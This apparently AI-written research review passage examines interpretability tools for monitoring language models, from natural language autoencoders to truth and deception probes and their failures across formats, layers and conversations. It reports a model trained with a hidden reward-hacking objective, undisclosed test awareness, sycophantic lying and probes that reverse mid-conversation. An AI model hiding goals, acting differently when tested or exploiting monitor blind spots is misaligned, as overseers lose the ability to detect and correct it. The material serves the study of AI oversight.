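Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, and trains the reconstructor to rebuild it more accurately. The score is:

*share of variance explained = 1 − average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation*

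No one has to label concepts, but copies that are new to this task write nonsense. Both therefore train first on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4. The main training then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

An NLA relies on text of this length expressing enough of an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it. It doesn't require each concept to have its own direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether parts of the text correspond to parts of the model's processing by editing explanations of Opus 4.6's activations as it completed a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". They changed the references to rabbits and their rhymes so that the text described a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some completions were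 garbled. The edit therefore captured part of the rhyme plan but couldn't replace it cleanly.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make each sentence true

The reconstruction score applies to the whole explanation, so an explanation can score highly even if one of its sentences is false. In a toy activation (5, 1), suppose the first number represents a Korean dynasty and the second distinguishes two of its kings. If the explanation names the right dynasty but the wrong king, the reconstruction might be (5, −1). With a mean activation of (0, 0), the squared error is 4 and the squared distance from the mean is 26, so the explanation scores 1 − 4/26, or about 0.85.

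Real explanations contain errors of this kind. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved.

A false detail may sometimes help the reconstructor. For example, mentioning the wrong king could move its output towards the right dynasty. When the researchers deleted individual claims, removing true ones damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones did. But removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one sentence.

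The two copies could also develop a private code, because an explanation doesn't have to be readable to score well. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the explanations became garbled while the score kept rising. In the finished NLAs, paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly, which is evidence that they don't use a private code. But the verbalizer could still be guessing, because it is a full language model. It can read "Korean dynasty" in an activation and add a plausible king that the activation doesn't contain.

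People can check claims about the input against the original text, but they have no such record for a claim like "the model suspects a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes and for claims that recur at several tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. They also recommend confirming a finding with another method. An NLA's output suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 had replied to English prompts in Russian because it treated the user as a Russian speaker. The team then found training data with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language.

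### Audits and signs of test awareness

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an auditing game in which AI agents had to find why a variant of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The variant had a hidden objective of exploiting reward-model biases, the same one the J-lens researchers studied. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the cause in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

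That is a clear improvement, but the success rate is still low, and it depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model biases. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they mentioned some of the resulting behaviours. Agents that could search the pretraining data found the cause easily without an NLA, and having one didn't help them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also changed an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought it had undervalued. The change makes sense for their question, but it favours tools that read activations.

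They also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test. For each transcript, they explained the activations at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if a grading model found recognition in any explanation. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

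The measurements changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and mostly fell when they made the prompts more realistic. But the measurements don't give the probability that the model represents a situation as a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected test awareness less often than the model stated it outright, apparently because the 50 tokens it read didn't include the relevant sentences. Reading more tokens would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms, as with any alarm that combines many readings.

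### Going back to individual neurons

A transformer already contains units that no one has to train separately. Each neuron in an MLP block has a fixed output vector, and the context determines how strongly the neuron adds that vector to the residual stream:

*MLP output = strength 1 × vector 1 + strength 2 × vector 2 + … + offset*

This looks like an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact. A neuron with the output vector (2, −1) adds nothing when its strength is 0 and adds (6, −3) when its strength is 3. In many recent models, the strength is the product of two numbers calculated from the context, one of which is a gate that can shut the neuron off.

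There is also a mathematical reason to treat neurons as special. One can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights without changing the model's behaviour. This generally fails for neurons because the block processes each neuron's input separately, so the result depends on which directions the neurons occupy. Suppose a block sets negative inputs to zero, turning (3, −3) into (3, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (4.24, 0), which the block leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3) instead of (3, 0).

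However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is why researchers turned to learned dictionaries. A monitor could combine several neurons with a linear probe, but the probe would again need labelled examples and might rely on misleading cues. Neurons in MLP blocks also don't capture what attention blocks add to the residual stream.

The J-lens experiments offer indirect evidence about whether neurons are good units for dividing activations. The researchers fed different directions into the next MLP block and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did, while single neurons' output vectors had about the same effect as random directions. The next block therefore doesn't seem especially sensitive to what one neuron adds, though the researchers call this measure approximate because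 the block's response also depends on the rest of the activation.

Neurons are easier to compare between versions of a model than SAE features are. A neuron keeps its position in the model after finetuning, so a developer can run both versions on the same text and compare how strongly it activates, without first having to match features between two SAEs. The neuron's function may still change, because finetuning can alter its inputs, its output vector and how later layers use its output.

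### Starting from a theory of concepts

The methods so far assume that useful units exist and then look for them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive what the units should be. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as tense or sentiment, generate both a text and its next token. Under three conditions, the activation from which a model predicts the next token is approximately:

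*activation ≈ mixing matrix × log probabilities of the concepts, given the text + offset*

The "log probabilities" are the logarithms of how likely each possible value of each concept is. ConCA is designed to undo the mixing without labels. It uses a linear encoder and decoder like an SAE's, but between them it normalises the values instead of setting negative ones to zero.

ConCA also differs from an SAE in its sparsity penalty, which it applies to an approximation of the concepts' probabilities. This pushes most concepts towards absence. An L1 penalty on the log probabilities would push them towards 0 instead. In an SAE, a strength of 0 means that a feature is absent, but a log probability of 0 means a probability of 1, so the concept is certainly present. For example, if four concepts have probabilities of 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, their logarithms are −0.01, −3.91, −4.61 and −4.61. Pushing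 all four logarithms towards 0 would make the three unlikely concepts look present.

The theorem requires the output vectors of different tokens to vary in every dimension, which is easy to accept. It also requires the text to leave almost no doubt about any concept. This second requirement seriously limits its use for monitoring, because an operator may most want a reading when a message could be either sincere or deceptive.

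The last condition is that knowing the next token barely changes the concepts' probabilities. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a token usually relates to only a few concepts. But the condition compares probabilities over all concepts together, so one large change is enough to violate it. If the concept "French" has a probability of 0.95 when the next token is "bonjour" and 0.02 when it is "hello", the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.93, while the theorem requires it to approach zero. The method might still work on real models, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would work for such a concept.

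Even if the equation holds, superposition leaves it with many solutions. Liu and colleagues use sparsity to choose among them but acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit equally well. Training ConCA repeatedly can therefore produce different solutions, as it can with SAEs.

### ConCA against SAEs

Liu and colleagues trained ConCA and three kinds of SAE on models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. To test whether the learned features matched known concepts, they fitted a supervised linear classifier for each of the 27 concepts in Park and colleagues' word pairs, then measured how closely an unsupervised feature's readings correlated with the classifier's. The best version of ConCA reached correlations of about 0.70–0.80, compared with 0.60–0.70 for the SAEs. However, one kind of SAE reconstructed activations more accurately.

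This is evidence that ConCA finds those concepts better than the SAEs did. But the measure of success comes from the same theorem as ConCA, since the classifiers estimate the log probabilities that ConCA tries to recover. ConCA could also have learned different features with each training seed, even though the average correlations were similar.

Changing one concept in a text also changed fewer ConCA features than SAE features. This could mean ConCA separates concepts better, but features that respond weakly to everything would produce a similar result.

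In a more practical test, the team trained classifiers on the features using 4 to 128 labelled examples from each of 113 datasets. ConCA often had a higher AUROC than the SAEs, but the differences weren't statistically significant. On eight datasets with changed inputs, such as inserted letters or translated text, ConCA did better than the SAEs in nearly all settings. But beating SAEs is a modest achievement for a monitor, since SAE features hadn't consistently improved on ordinary probes.

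### Choosing between the methods

None of the four needs labelled concepts to produce its first readings, but all of them need some human judgement before those readings can raise an alarm:

| Method | Labels needed | Repeatability | Cost per token | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | None to build; someone must choose the words to watch | No random starting weights; depends on the prompts used for averaging | One dot product per layer to track a word | Misses automatic processing, names of several tokens and relations between concepts |
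| NLA | No concept labels; needs model-written summaries and a grader for alarms | Wording varies each time; separate training runs may also differ | About 500 generated tokens | Invents details; results depend on the layer |
| Neurons | None to read; examples needed to find relevant ones | Exact for the same model and input | Almost nothing, because the model already computes them | One neuron can respond to several concepts |
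| ConCA | None to train; examples needed to name features | Sparse solutions may differ between runs | One pass through a small encoder | Strong theoretical conditions; no significant gain with few labels |

These methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, tracking one J-lens word at one layer takes 4,096 multiplications per token, and ranking a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes about 540 million. To describe one activation, an NLA runs a copy of the whole model about 500 times, once for each token it writes. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would therefore mean writing about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider reading every token impractical beyond roughly that transcript length. Training an NLA also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage took a day and a half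 on 16 H100 processors.

Researchers could use an NLA and the J-lens, like SAEs, to find candidate concepts for an ordinary probe to monitor. The examples used to fit and test the probe would need to include replies in which both tools found nothing, or the probe could miss the same things the tools miss.

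## Does a concept keep its direction across wordings, formats and layers?

To fit a probe, a researcher chooses examples in some wording and format, and a layer to read. Someone else could use multiple-choice questions instead of open ones, or layer 20 instead of layer 15, and give the resulting direction the same name. If the two directions differ, a probe fitted on one kind of input may fail on the other. How easily a developer can repair the probe depends on whether the wording, the format or the layer changed.

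Suppose that in the fitting examples, a concept moves the activation from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 2). The difference of means is (4, 0, 2), which scores these two activations 0 and 20, so the threshold is 10. On a new kind of input, three things could go wrong:

| What changes | Concept absent | Concept present | Scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the threshold | (3, 0, 0) | (7, 0, 2) | 12 and 32 | Raise the threshold to 22 |
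| The direction | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | 0 and 0 | Collect labelled examples of the new kind and refit |
| Part of the direction, because the concept has several | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 2) | 0 and 4 | Fit on both kinds together, which gives (2, 2, 2) and scores of 0 and 12 on each |

In the last row, a threshold of 2 would also separate the two toy activations. But real activations vary within each group, and that variation can hide a gap of 4 much more easily than a gap of 20.

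### One task in three formats

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it answers "dirty". A function vector summarises such a task by adding up the outputs of a small set of attention heads. When researchers add the antonym vector to the model's activations as it reads only "fast:", the model tends to answer "slow". This made it natural to treat a function vector as the model's representation of the underlying concept, in this case antonymy.

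In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested that idea on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). They used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, and causes and effects. Each appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

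They chose attention heads in two ways:

- For function vectors, they looked for heads that cause correct answers. They scrambled the examples in a prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →"), replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "dirty".
- For what they call concept vectors, they looked for heads that respond alike to prompts with the same relation. They calculated the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They then ranked heads by how well these similarities matched a table with 1 for pairs that share a relation, whatever the format, and 0 for all other pairs.

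The function or concept vector for a prompt is the sum of the outputs of the few top-ranked heads.

Function vectors clustered by question format. For the same relation, those from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors clustered mainly by relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average cosine between vectors from the same format was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors. The methods for finding the two kinds of vectors also picked different attention heads, with at most four in common among the top 20 in any model.

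In one example, function vectors for antonyms also carried the language or answer format of the prompts they came from. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French, followed by the word "salty", and then added an antonym vector taken from each format. The function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French questions instead raised the probability of the first syllables of French antonyms, and the one from multiple choice mostly raised that of an opening bracket. Concept vectors from the three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, but they had little effect when the prompt contained no antonyms.

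The activations that contribute most to an answer can therefore be among the least stable across formats. A monitor that had to recognise a task in any format would do better with the concept-vector heads. However, Opiełka and colleagues selected those heads for agreement across these same three formats, so a format not used in the selection would be a stricter test.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) had earlier shown that some concepts have no such stable vector. In the two Llama models, concept vectors for the same verbal relation had an average cosine of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. The vectors for "antonym" and "category" were stable in this way, but those for "previous" and "next" were not. Some prompts for "next" used familiar lists, as in "Monday → Tuesday". Others showed a row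 of letters or words with a star in it, and the answer was the first item after the star. The vectors grouped by prompt type (familiar list, letters or words) rather than by relation. A search through single attention heads could have missed a representation spread across many of them, but the result is consistent with these models' trouble applying "next" to unfamiliar sequences.

The same paper found that the concept vector could match the right relation even when the model gave the wrong answer. The vector therefore shows which task the model has recognised, but not whether it will answer correctly.

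### Truth across subjects

Truth directions are also inconsistent. Marks and Tegmark found that the main axis of variation in LLaMA-2-13B's representations of true and false statements about cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. But the truth direction for "x is larger than y" statements was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y" statements, whereas in the 70B model both kinds of statement had the same truth direction. At layer 12 of the 13B model, the truth direction for city statements was roughly perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added.

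They suggest that a second feature could cause this, such as how closely two things are associated. Among plain city statements, the true ones pair associated names, like "Beijing" and "China". Among the negated ones, the false statements do. Let the first number of a toy activation represent truth and the second represent association:

| Statements | True | False | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
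| Plain | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Negated | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |

The two differences are perpendicular, although truth has the same direction, (1, 0), in both rows. Their cosine would be −0.8 if the model represented association three times as strongly, and 0.8 if it represented truth three times as strongly. A low cosine between two fitted directions therefore doesn't show that the concept's direction has changed. Averaging the differences gives (2, 0), so pooling plain and negated statements removes the interference from association.

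Researchers have also tested probes that predict whether the model's own answer is correct, which is harder than judging a simple statement. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted one such probe on each of seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two sets of trivia questions, where the probe directions had a cosine above 0.7. For most other pairs of datasets, the cosine was below 0.5 and the probes transferred poorly.

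Calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates how different they are, since a cosine of 0.4 is far above chance in the 3,584 dimensions of the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Cosine similarity predicted transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59.

A better predictor takes account of how much activations vary in each dimension. Take two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their cosine is −0.98, so they look almost opposite. But suppose the first number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second, independent of it, only 0.1. The second number then hardly affects either score, and the scores have a correlation of 0.98. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that does this calculation:

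*adjusted cosine of u and v = u · (covariance × v) / √[(u · (covariance × u)) × (v · (covariance × v))]*

The adjusted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the truth probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly to be expected, because the adjusted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will be accurate too. Calculating it also requires a probe fitted on the new kind of input, so researchers can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one before they have labelled examples.

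### Kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but all of them did barely better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a made-up biography in which the user claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to that answer. In the control, the question and biography were the same but the preferred answer was different, and the model kept its original reply.

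The second kind came from telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted the *true* statements as lies here, because the user expected false ones, whereas the definition that von Klinski and colleagues used for their role-playing characters would count the false statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 under one definition and 0 under the other. Some apparent failures to generalise are therefore disagreements about how to define the concept, and no training method can satisfy both definitions.

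A probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one. To see what it relied on, Ying and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. They found five mutually perpendicular directions that each worked across all the kinds. After they also removed directions shared by only some kinds, they could still fit directions that worked on one kind and were near chance on the rest. "Truth" in this model therefore refers to many directions, some broad and some narrow, and a probe fitted on a single kind can mix them.

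A probe's performance depends on the format of its training examples as well as the kind of lie. Von Klinski and colleagues trained two probes on the same true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. They trained the first on the bare statements and the second on the statements presented as an assistant's replies in a chat, using activations at the marker that ends a turn. On Llama 3.3 70B, when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.607 and the second 0.885. The facts and labels were identical, so the difference came from the format and the token position. Von Klinski and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Kretschmar and colleagues in which earlier deception probes failed to generalise.

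### From one layer to the next

A direction fitted at one layer can fail at another even if the model never erases anything. Suppose that a concept adds (2, 0) to the activation at layer 10, and that later layers add (0, 6) whenever the concept is present. By layer 20, the difference between activations with and without the concept is (2, 6), whose cosine with the original direction is only 0.32. The difference along the original direction is still 2, but later layers have also added other content. If that content varies by about 3 along this direction, the difference is hard to detect.

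In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how the directions of 17 concepts change across layers in 29 models, using the difference of means at each layer and about 250 pairs of sentences per concept. Henry first divided the layers into zones, a term from *The Concept Allocation Zone*. Each zone surrounds one peak in how well the concept separates, and a concept had 2.2 zones per model on average. The cosine between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone averaged 0.285, and it was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the combinations of concept and model.

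For comparison, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and fitted a direction to each half at the same layer. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models, so small samples alone don't explain the change. This check slightly understates the noise, because the halves came from the layer with the clearest separation and directions at the start of a zone are noisier. The 0.285 figure also depends on where the method draws the zones, since longer zones leave more room for change. The largest change between two neighbouring layers depends less on the zone boundaries, and the average cosine there was about 0.62.

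The evidence that directions stop changing much afterwards is weaker. The average cosine between the last layer of a zone and the next layer was 0.906, but 45% of these comparisons compared the model's final layer with itself. Without them, the average was 0.828. Henry did not measure how directions change after that next layer.

Henry also removed the concept's direction from the activations and checked how much separation remained at the output. Removing it just after each zone worked better than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. But removing it there worked better than removing it at other layers of similar depth in only 263 of 493 cases, which is consistent with chance. The advantage therefore came from using a later layer, not from waiting until the direction had settled.

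As with *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry has withdrawn several claims since the first version, and acknowledges that the comparison with peak layers has not been independently tested within this research programme. A companion paper reports almost the same success rate, but from the same run. Human reviewers also judged only about 63% of the ratings for the deception pairs valid, because many of the contrasting sentences expressed the opposite of deception rather than just its absence.

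Marks and Tegmark provide some independent support for the broader finding. They found that the directions for plain and negated city statements went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. Henry also cites Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the arrangement of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stable across much of the model's depth. This is compatible with the rotation, because the angles between concepts would stay the same if every concept's direction turned in the same way.

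Rotation between layers matters little to an operator who fits a probe at one layer and always reads that layer. Moving the probe to another layer, however, requires refitting it and setting a new threshold.

### The same word in different contexts

Within a layer, the surrounding text also moves a concept's representation. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (ICML 2026), Hu, Niu and Varma measured this for about 1,000 words in 23 models. They placed each word in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that drew attention to a specific aspect of the concept, such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. They then calculated the word's displacement in each of the five sentences by subtracting its activation in the neutral one.

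The words shared a good part of the movement, but context did not add the same vector to every word. The displacements typically pointed 38–50 degrees away from their average direction, whereas random directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees away.

A new threshold can correct for the shared part but not for the part specific to each word, because that part can change which of two inputs scores higher.

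More abstract words moved in more varied directions (rank correlations between concreteness and deviation from the average direction were −0.21 to −0.41). Abstract concepts such as deception may therefore have less consistent directions too. This evidence is indirect, because Hu and colleagues read the activation of a single word in a short template, whereas a deception monitor has to detect a property of a whole reply.

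They also used knowledge of which words moved alike in one model to predict, better than chance, how other words would move in a second model. So the relations between concepts can be stable while their positions change. That may help researchers compare models, but an alarm depends on the positions because it compares a score with a fixed threshold.

### What recalibration and pooled data can repair

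Recalibration works when the old probe still ranks inputs correctly and only the level of the scores has changed. A developer can check by measuring the old probe's AUROC on the new inputs. If it is high but the false alarm rate is wrong, a new threshold is enough. If it is near 0.5, no threshold will help. If it is well below 0.5, the scores are informative but reversed, as with the "Did you lie?" probe on role-played answers or the scores that Lampinen and colleagues saw flip during conversations. Reversing the scores would correct them on those inputs but make them wrong on ordinary ones, so the operator would have to recognise which kind each input was.

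Choosing the right probe is easy for multiple-choice questions, where an operator could use a separate one. It is much harder for lies, because the operator doesn't know in advance whether a reply is sycophantic. Training one probe on several kinds of lie avoids this choice, and Ying and colleagues showed that such a probe can work for every kind it was trained on.

A probe that works on those kinds of input may still fail on a new one. In the first toy example, suppose a developer pools the original inputs with those whose direction changed completely. The cases where the concept is present are (4, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 0), so the pooled direction is (2, 2, 1), which scores them 10 and 8. The probe detects both even though they share no dimension. If a third kind of input represented the concept along a fourth dimension, the probe would miss it. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general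 directions may likewise be combinations of specific ones.

Researchers can test whether a concept keeps its direction by fitting a probe without one kind of input and then testing it on that kind. Azizian and colleagues trained on six of seven datasets and tested on the one left out, and performance dropped substantially each time. No weighted combination of the six separate probes matched a probe fitted on the omitted dataset. However, Ying and colleagues cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), which reports that probes trained on more than 40 datasets did transfer to new tasks. Six datasets may be too few, or probes for the correctness of a model's own answers may transfer less well across tasks than probes for the truth of a statement.

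A large training set can still produce a poor probe if all its examples share the same misleading cue. The largest set that von Klinski and colleagues examined had 129,776 responses, but the probe trained on it scored lowest on their test with square and round brackets. Their own probe, trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, scored 1.000. However, they knew to add examples of wrong answers given on request only because they already suspected that obedience was the problem.

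## Does a concept reading keep its meaning through a conversation?

The changes of format and subject described so far happened between separate inputs. A conversation can also change what a reading means partway through a single input, even with the same model, layer and probe. Earlier turns influence how the model processes later ones, so the same statement can produce different activations at turn 1 and turn 10.

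### Measuring factuality turn by turn

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse its correct answer, so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) for a conversation about AI consciousness.

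Gemma didn't choose the answers for this measurement. The researchers put each question after the conversation so far, supplied "Yes" as the reply in one run and "No" in another, and saved the activation at the answer token. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate correct from incorrect answers, then summarised its scores as a margin:

*margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer)*

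Suppose a probe scores a correct and an incorrect answer to each of two questions. Before a conversation, the correct answers score 3 and 2 and the incorrect ones −2 and −1, so the total margin is 5 + 3 = 8. Afterwards, the correct answers score −4 and −3, while the incorrect answers' scores are unchanged. The total margin is now −2 + (−2) = −4, because the probe scores each incorrect answer above the correct one.

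All four scores are also below zero, so an alarm with a threshold of 0 would mark every answer as false. The margin doesn't show this second problem, because an equal shift in both answers' scores cancels out. Gemma's scores showed both problems in the conversation about consciousness, where they reversed and also moved towards "not factual" for all answers.

### Opposite day

In one test conversation of only three turns, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, including one where the model said that all Fortune 500 companies were based in Antarctica. The margin for generic questions fell after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both probes reversed in a second model, Qwen3 14B, though the results were noisier.

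The probe might have learned to detect the expected answer, which is usually also the true one, much as the lie detectors responded to obedience.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by the real facts, and refitted the probe. They used this more robust probe for the longer conversations.

### Consciousness and chakras

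They replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part. One was a published discussion about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually called itself a god.

In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of context.

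Gemma's own answers are a separate measurement. This is how often they were correct:

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question incorrectly. The probe also scored the incorrect answers as more factual overall, so an operator relying on it to catch false answers would have had no warning.

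The consciousness results are harder to interpret because people disagree about whether a language model could have experiences. The chakra questions have less ambiguous answers.

Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth without labels, did no better. After the conversations, it often did worse than chance even on generic facts.

### Did the axis move, or the statements?

A probe can fail during a conversation because the model starts to represent truth along a different direction, or because particular statements change sides along the same direction. Suppose the probe reads the first of two numbers:

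| Statement | Before | If the axis moves | If the statements move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, true | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Generic, false | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) | (−3, 0) |
| On the topic, true | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| On the topic, false | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (2, 0) |

If the axis moves, the old probe scores everything 0, and a developer can repair it by refitting it on generic facts in the new context. If the statements move instead, refitting on generic facts gives the same direction as before, and the probe still misclassifies statements about the conversation's topic.

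Gemma's results look like the last column. The old direction still separated generic facts, while the statements about chakras and consciousness had changed sides.

However, Gemma might still have represented the truth about those topics along a direction that this probe didn't read. Ying and colleagues found several truth directions in one model, some of which worked only for particular kinds of statement. One could look for such a direction in Gemma by training a probe on topical questions from several of these conversations and testing it on another conversation.

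### A broken truth detector or a working role detector

The probe failed as a truth detector, but it may have correctly tracked what the character Gemma was playing would treat as true. Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit this explanation.

The researchers replayed a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. In another test, they extended the chakra conversation with a turn in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved much of the way back but stayed below zero. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

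Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. Adding a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun to Gemma's context barely changed them. A story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious changed them somewhat more. A story about an idea therefore seems to affect the readings less than a conversation in which Gemma appears to have argued for it.

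Which label is right depends on what the operator wants to know. A high factuality score on a single reply could come from an ordinary assistant telling the truth or from a self-declared god making a false claim, so an operator trying to protect users from false information can't rely on it. An operator could use the reversal to detect whether the model has taken on an unusual character, but only by testing statements already known to be true or false.

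The evidence for this role-playing explanation is limited. Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and few concepts, and didn't identify the mechanism behind the changes. Asking the test question might change the role the model is playing. They also read the activation after the answer had appeared, so they couldn't easily test whether what the probe measured had influenced that answer.

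A separate steering experiment used a direction fitted at the token before the answer. Adding this direction in an empty context pushed Gemma towards "yes". Adding it after the chakra conversation pushed Gemma away from "yes", while adding it after the consciousness conversation had roughly the same effect as in an empty context. A developer who had tested only the consciousness conversation would have wrongly concluded that the intervention was safe to use in long conversations.

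### Drift from the default assistant

If some readings depend on the role a model is playing, measuring that role directly would help. *The Assistant Axis* does this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked each model 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a reviewer or a ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of those averages from the average for the default assistant. A higher reading along the resulting direction means that the model is acting more like the default assistant.

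They then ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, with other language models playing the users. The readings stayed close to normal during coding and writing help. They fell substantially in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, for all three models and all three simulated users.

The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's reading, but only 10% of the variation in how much the reading had changed since the previous reply. The reading therefore depends heavily on what the user has just asked, whereas "drift" suggests a gradual build-up. However, users also choose their messages in response to the conversation so far.

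The reading can also recover. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and consistently answered unethical questions. After it then answered several ordinary requests for explanations, its reading returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half the attempts.

To test whether the reading predicts harm, the researchers gave Qwen and the other models a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. Less assistant-like readings in the first turn correlated with more harmful replies in the second, but the correlations of 0.39–0.52 leave at least 73% of the variation unexplained. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful replies. A low reading therefore shows that the model has left its usual character, but not whether the new character is dangerous.

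### Do behaviours carry over between turns?

An operator who scores every reply also needs to know how much one reply tells us about the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured whether refusals, false answers and sycophancy persist. They add two probabilities:

*persistence = P(behaviour now | behaviour last turn) + P(no behaviour now | no behaviour last turn)*

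On a set of potentially harmful questions called Do-Not-Answer, three open models refused 89% of the time after a turn with a refusal, and didn't refuse 70% of the time after a turn without one. These two rates add up to 1.59, whereas they would add up to 1 if the previous turn made no difference. For false answers to general-knowledge questions, the equivalent sum was only about 1.12.

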